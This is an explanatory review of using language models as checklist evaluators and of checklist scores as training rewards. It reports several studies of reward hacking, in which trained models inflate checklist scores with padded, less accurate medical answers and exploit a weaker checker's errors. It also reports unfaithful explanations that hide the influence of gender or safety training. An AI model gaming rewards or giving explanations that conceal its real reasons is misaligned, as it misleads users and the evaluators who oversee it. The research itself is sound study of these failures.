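A second model can be useful as a filter even if it shares some of the first one's weaknesses. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026), one language model explained in plain English what influenced another program's predictions, such as which facts about a person mattered most in predicting income. A second model, the verifier, then considered whether the explanation was faithful, coherent, complete and free of invented claims. It gave a single verdict, accept or reject, covering all four criteria.

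The best pair used gpt-oss:20b to write 940 explanations and qwen3:30b to verify them. The researchers also judged every explanation themselves:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 731 correct explanations | 713 | 18 |
| 209 faulty explanations | 27 | 182 |

Mermigkis and colleagues report that verification raised accuracy from 77.8% to 95.21%, but the first figure is the share of explanations that were correct, and the second is the share of the verifier's decisions that were correct. The fairest comparison with 77.8% is the share of accepted explanations that were correct, which is 713 of 740, or 96.4%. The filter worked well, though it rejected 18 correct explanations. It accepted 98% of correct explanations (TPR) and rejected 87% of incorrect ones (TNR).

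The result was very different when deepseek-r1:14b verified the same explanations. It accepted 200 of the 209 faulty ones, and its decisions were correct 76.3% of the time, slightly less often than if it had accepted every explanation.

The verifier's instructions may also matter. On artificially damaged explanations, qwen3:30b scored 100% with a detailed list of 15 instructions and 93.3% without it. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 cases, where the difference would be two explanations.

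In another test, the writer received the verifier's objections and could revise a faulty explanation up to ten times. With most pairs of models, the verifier eventually accepted 63 of 65 explanations. This is weak evidence that the revisions fixed the faults, because a verifier that misses some errors is more likely to accept a faulty explanation when it checks many versions. If it accepted each faulty version with a probability of 13%, as in the table, and its decisions were independent, it would accept at least one of ten about 75% of the time.

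### Choosing answers for human review

People can correct errors that models share, but they need to know which answers to check. Disagreement between models is a simple warning sign. Pan and colleagues tested four models on 506 disputed requirements that people had labelled. When all four gave the same answer on a second attempt, it was correct 96.6% of the time. When they still disagreed, the majority answer was correct only 69.5% of the time, and the best single model was correct 79.9% of the time.

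A checker's confidence can also help decide which answers to recheck. On six of the seven collections of graded criteria, Jev and the Decider were less confident on average when they were wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident answers and passed the others to a language model. The system often cost less than half as much as the best language model alone. But with the inexpensive language models, it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single model, partly because it kept the decision model's confident errors, most of which the language model would have repeated anyway.

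Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to find errors on which a panel agrees. Their method, SCUR, looks for three warning signs without using human labels:

- The panel's average probability is close to 50%.
- A model's probability is itself uncertain, or doesn't fit what the other models' answers would predict.
- The answers change when the researchers swap the order of the options or reword the instructions.

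SCUR converts each sign into a percentile from 0 to 1, by comparing the item with a reference set. It then combines the percentiles:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁) × (1 − z₂) × (1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

On one item, the panel voted for the wrong answer by 60% to 40%. The item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, and its SCUR risk was 0.79. On another item, every model chose the same wrong answer, but SCUR gave a risk of 0.97 because the models' probabilities were unusually sensitive to changes in how the researchers presented the item.

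Ba and colleagues tested the method on five collections. Accepting only the 80% of verdicts with the lowest risk raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, and accepting only the lowest-risk half raised it by 12.2. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's error rate was 34% overall and 20% in the lowest-risk half. Most of the tests involved choosing between two answers, and none used a checklist. The method should be adaptable to yes/no questions, which also have two options, but it needs the probability that each model assigns to "yes" and "no".

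## What correct answers can still miss

Even a checker that makes no mistakes can give a bad text full marks, because it answers only the questions on the checklist.

### Gaps in the checklist

Suppose a leaflet explains why patients should take a new drug: "It halves the risk of a stroke, so it is worth taking." An evaluator might ask three questions, modelled on the ones about the violin:

- Does the explanation say how the drug affects the risk of a stroke?
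- Is it true that the drug halves that risk?
- Is a lower risk of a stroke a reason to take the drug?

The correct answer to each is "yes". Suppose, though, that among 10,000 patients, the drug cuts the number of strokes from two to one but causes serious bleeding in 50. The leaflet is then misleading, although its facts are right. The evaluator could add a question about side effects, but the next leaflet may leave out something else.

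*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a real case of a language model's response to a medical emergency that doesn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in. The correct answer to the question "Does the answer tell the user to call 911?" is "yes", but a frightened reader may stop reading before reaching that instruction.

Some qualities depend on the whole text, such as relevance, emphasis, consistency between the parts, how easily a reader can find the main advice, and whether the length suits the request. A text can also contain false statements that none of the questions mention.

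Checklists tend to have such gaps because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 checklist items by what they check for. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check whether statements are true, or that something is absent, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the items, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

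*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested how much such gaps matter, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again with an ordinary weighted checklist:

| Edit to the answer | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 |
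| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The needless test did not lower the score because no requirement prohibited it. Deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly, partly because of how the score is calculated. If a checklist has 30 equally weighted requirements, even the most important one is worth only about three points out of 100.

An evaluator can add a question about the whole text, such as "Would a patient who followed this advice be safe?" Such a question covers more than a small one does, but two careful readers may answer it differently, which small questions are meant to prevent.

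### Agreement between models without agreement with people

When checkers disagree about a requirement, its wording may be unclear. An evaluator could therefore have a model rewrite the disputed requirements, without collecting any human labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea in October 2026 on SummEval, Topical-Chat and HealthBench:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 split the instructions for the human raters of SummEval and Topical-Chat into small criteria. With HealthBench's 34 existing criteria, this made 75.
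2. Five models from three companies judged about a fifth of the texts on each criterion.
3. For each quality, such as fluency, a program picked the criteria on which the models disagreed most, up to five and never more than half.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the 23 selected criteria after seeing the disputed texts and the models' reasons.
5. The five models judged the remaining texts with the original and the rewritten instructions.

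As a control, Claude Opus 5.5 also rewrote 23 randomly chosen criteria from among those the program had not picked. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance and used human labels only to measure the outcome. The table shows how agreement changed after the disputed criteria were clarified, with 95% intervals. Agreement between models is Krippendorff's alpha, and each collection has its own measure of agreement with people:

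| Collection | Agreement between models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 in Kendall's tau (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 in macro-F1 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 in Spearman correlation (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, the only change in the table that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Rewriting the randomly chosen criteria left alpha almost unchanged, so it mattered which criteria the model rewrote. Despite the higher alpha, the models came no closer to the experts' ratings.

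On all three collections, the control agreed slightly better with people than the clarified version did. The differences, from 0.007 to 0.022, are small enough to be due to chance.

Disagreement between models shows where a criterion is unclear, but not what the human raters took it to mean. Suppose a criterion requires a summary to contain only important information, and the models disagree about whether background details count. Rewriting the criterion to exclude background would make the models agree, but on the wrong reading if the human raters had accepted background. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and the original instructions or a few human labels to decide how to fix them.

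The clearest result comes from SummEval, where the models rated texts from 1 to 5, so it applies mainly to ratings. HealthBench uses yes/no requirements, but the rewriting affected only 15% of its test items, so the study provides weaker evidence about checklists. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and may have read its wording in the same way.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, also used agreement between models as a signal, and agreement with people did rise. They deleted disputed questions instead of rewriting them. Each question gets a score for how consistently checkers can answer it:

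measurability = (1 + number of texts on which all checkers agree) / (2 + number of texts)

If three checkers agree on nine of ten texts, the question scores 10/12, or 0.83. If they agree on eight, it scores 0.75. The strictest version of the method keeps only questions that score at least 0.80. On JudgmentBench, a collection of legal tasks with human labels, this version raised the kappa between the majority answer and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

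The two findings are compatible. Models and people are more likely to agree once the hard questions are deleted, but the models don't get better at answering hard questions. Deleting them also leaves more gaps in the checklist. On two sets of financial tasks, the strictest version kept 286 of 624 questions and 81 of 195, fewer than half in each case. Chen, Sun and colleagues do not report the share of questions kept for JudgmentBench, so it is unclear how much coverage was lost to get the higher kappa.

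Agreement between models was also a poor guide to which legal questions they would answer as people did. The correlation between a question's measurability and the models' agreement with the human labels was only 0.13, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 in the financial tasks, where the reference labels came from a language model. The models also answered "yes" to 56 to 63% of the legal questions, compared with 47% for people, and keeping only the questions they agree on cannot remove a bias they all share.

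### Sound explanations and faithful ones

A checker can judge an explanation like "A violin is an instrument" from the text and general knowledge, because it is a statement about the world. Other explanations are supposed to describe how a model reached its answer, and they are faithful if they name what influenced that answer. Such an explanation can be sound without being faithful, and a checker that only reads it cannot tell whether it is faithful.

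*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time.

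The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. In one, the reasons were that nursing involves problem-solving and that only candidate B's description mentioned this skill. Both points are true and support the choice, so a checker could correctly answer "yes" to questions about each and still miss the influence of gender.

To measure faithfulness, Matton and colleagues changed the questions and watched what happened to the answers:

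1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes new versions with one concept changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each change affects the answers.
4. GPT-4o judges whether each explanation presents the concept as an influence.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

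The fourth step is a yes/no question about a text, so a checker can do part of the work. But collecting the new answers in the second step requires access to the model under test. For each change, the effect is:

effect = Σ P(answer after the change) × ln(P(answer after the change) / P(answer before the change))

The sum runs over the possible answers. In the nursing example, swapping the genders gives an effect of 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If the swap had made no difference, the effect would be 0. Gender therefore had a clear effect, but the explanations cited it 0% of the time.

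A faithfulness score of 1 means that explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and 0 means no relation. The table gives the scores with 90% intervals, on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
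| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three models. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

A model's explanation can leave out part of the reason for its answer. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the men's incomes, it often chose the man who had asked for help, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for its caution. They suggest that safety training made the model avoid a choice when the incomes were included.

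In a medical case, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder collapsed and then refused treatment in hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean less harmful explanations. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social bias questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than those of GPT-4o, which more often hid the influence of safety training.

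### How yes/no answers become a training reward

Evaluators usually apply a checklist to finished texts. In reinforcement learning, developers also use the results to train the model that wrote the texts. Each response gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

OpenAI described an early version of this for safety training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke this policy into statements such as "Response contains a short apology" and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true of a response. They then added a weighted sum to the usual reward for helpfulness:

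total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × P(statement 1 is true) + w₂ × P(statement 2 is true) + …

Suppose an apology has a weight of 0.5 and judgemental language a weight of −2. A response with a 90% probability of containing an apology and a 10% probability of being judgemental would gain 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. Mu and colleagues fitted the real weights to synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy.

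The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. The largest model tested as a checker judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly.

Many newer methods use the weighted share of "yes" answers as the whole reward. A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

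advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four responses have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely. If all four have the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Tied scores help explain why a more accurate checker doesn't always train a better model. Zhang and colleagues compared yes/no answers with ratings from 0 to 10 for each requirement. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but training on them produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings led to fewer ties, so more groups of responses gave the model something to learn from. The gains were at most about three percentage points.

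A single reward also treats every part of a response alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 solutions to maths problems. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 49.9% of the steps were correct in solutions with a wrong answer. A single reward would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those correct ones.

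In this method, the checker marks whether each checklist item applies and to which step. Good practices add up to 0.8 points, known mistakes subtract up to 1 point, and valuable extras add up to 1 point. Each total is divided equally among the items of that kind. With four items for good practice and two for mistakes, a step that shows two good practices and one mistake gets 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.1. The algorithm compares this score with those for the same step in other solutions and adds the result to a separate reward for the correct final answer.

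The method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks to 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for a single checklist reward. On a test of 30 competition problems, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Xie and colleagues call this share the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", but it doesn't measure whether the written steps describe what influenced the model, only whether they are correct.

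They also report that step-wise rewards reduced looping, in which a model keeps revising its work, from 48.1% to 26.5% of solutions. They attribute the looping to the single checklist reward, which gives credit for visible effort such as rechecking. Their figures support this only in part. The untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of solutions, but training with the single reward raised the average number of self-correction phrases per solution from 0.9 to 25.4, compared with 14.8 with step-wise rewards.

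### Higher checklist scores, worse answers

A model in training may learn to satisfy the questions without serving their purpose, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions, using GPT-OSS-120B to check its answers. A panel of three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the checklist.

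When the panel judged without the checklist, it rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. These ratings are consistent with the checklists, which mostly reward an answer for including things. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong.

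The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different test of quality. Its authors trained Qwen3-4B on one set of checklists, then scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench requirements. One set consisted of detailed requirements for each conversation, like the ones in training. The other consisted of requirements agreed by physicians, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked both:

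| Model | Detailed requirements | Physicians' requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted checklist score | 32.1 | 26.0 |

The physicians' requirements are yes/no questions too, so a checklist can detect this kind of damage if it includes the right questions. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' requirements for that conversation.

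The effect varies by subject. Scores on comparable measures of appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The science result is uncertain because two models disagreed when they compared science answers without a checklist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred them in 90.3%. An overall judgement is therefore not always a reliable test of a checklist.

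A model can also learn during training to exploit a checker's wrong answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. They regularly had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 score Qwen's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from GPT-4o-mini reached 72% by the end of training, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after 240 of 600 steps and then fell to about 28%. A stronger checker reduces this problem but cannot make up for requirements missing from the checklist, as the panel's preferences in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues show.

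### Reducing the incentive

One remedy is to combine the yes/no answers differently. With a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing the most important advice by including several easy details. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups related requirements and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

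This raised the score on the physicians' requirements from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping alone, with the original wording, raised it to 34.9. Limiting the length of the answers made them 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no checklist reward, did much better on the physicians' requirements, at 66.3, and about as well on the detailed ones, but it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%.

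Other methods change the checklist. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores for some qualities fall while the total score rises. They compare responses on each quality separately so that the qualities with the most questions don't dominate. They also use overall preferences to find qualities missing from the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the checklist before training begins.

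Yang and colleagues randomly drop 30 to 50% of the requirements at each training step so that the model can't rely on the same few. If several requirements cover nearly the same thing, it is better to drop them together. If three copies each have a separate 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time.

Randomly leaving out about half the requirements raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined during training, but by less. The model trained on the full checklist had peaked higher, at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, so stopping at that peak would have worked better than training to the end with omissions. But finding the peak requires regular tests with a checker that isn't used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as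 GPT-4o-mini.
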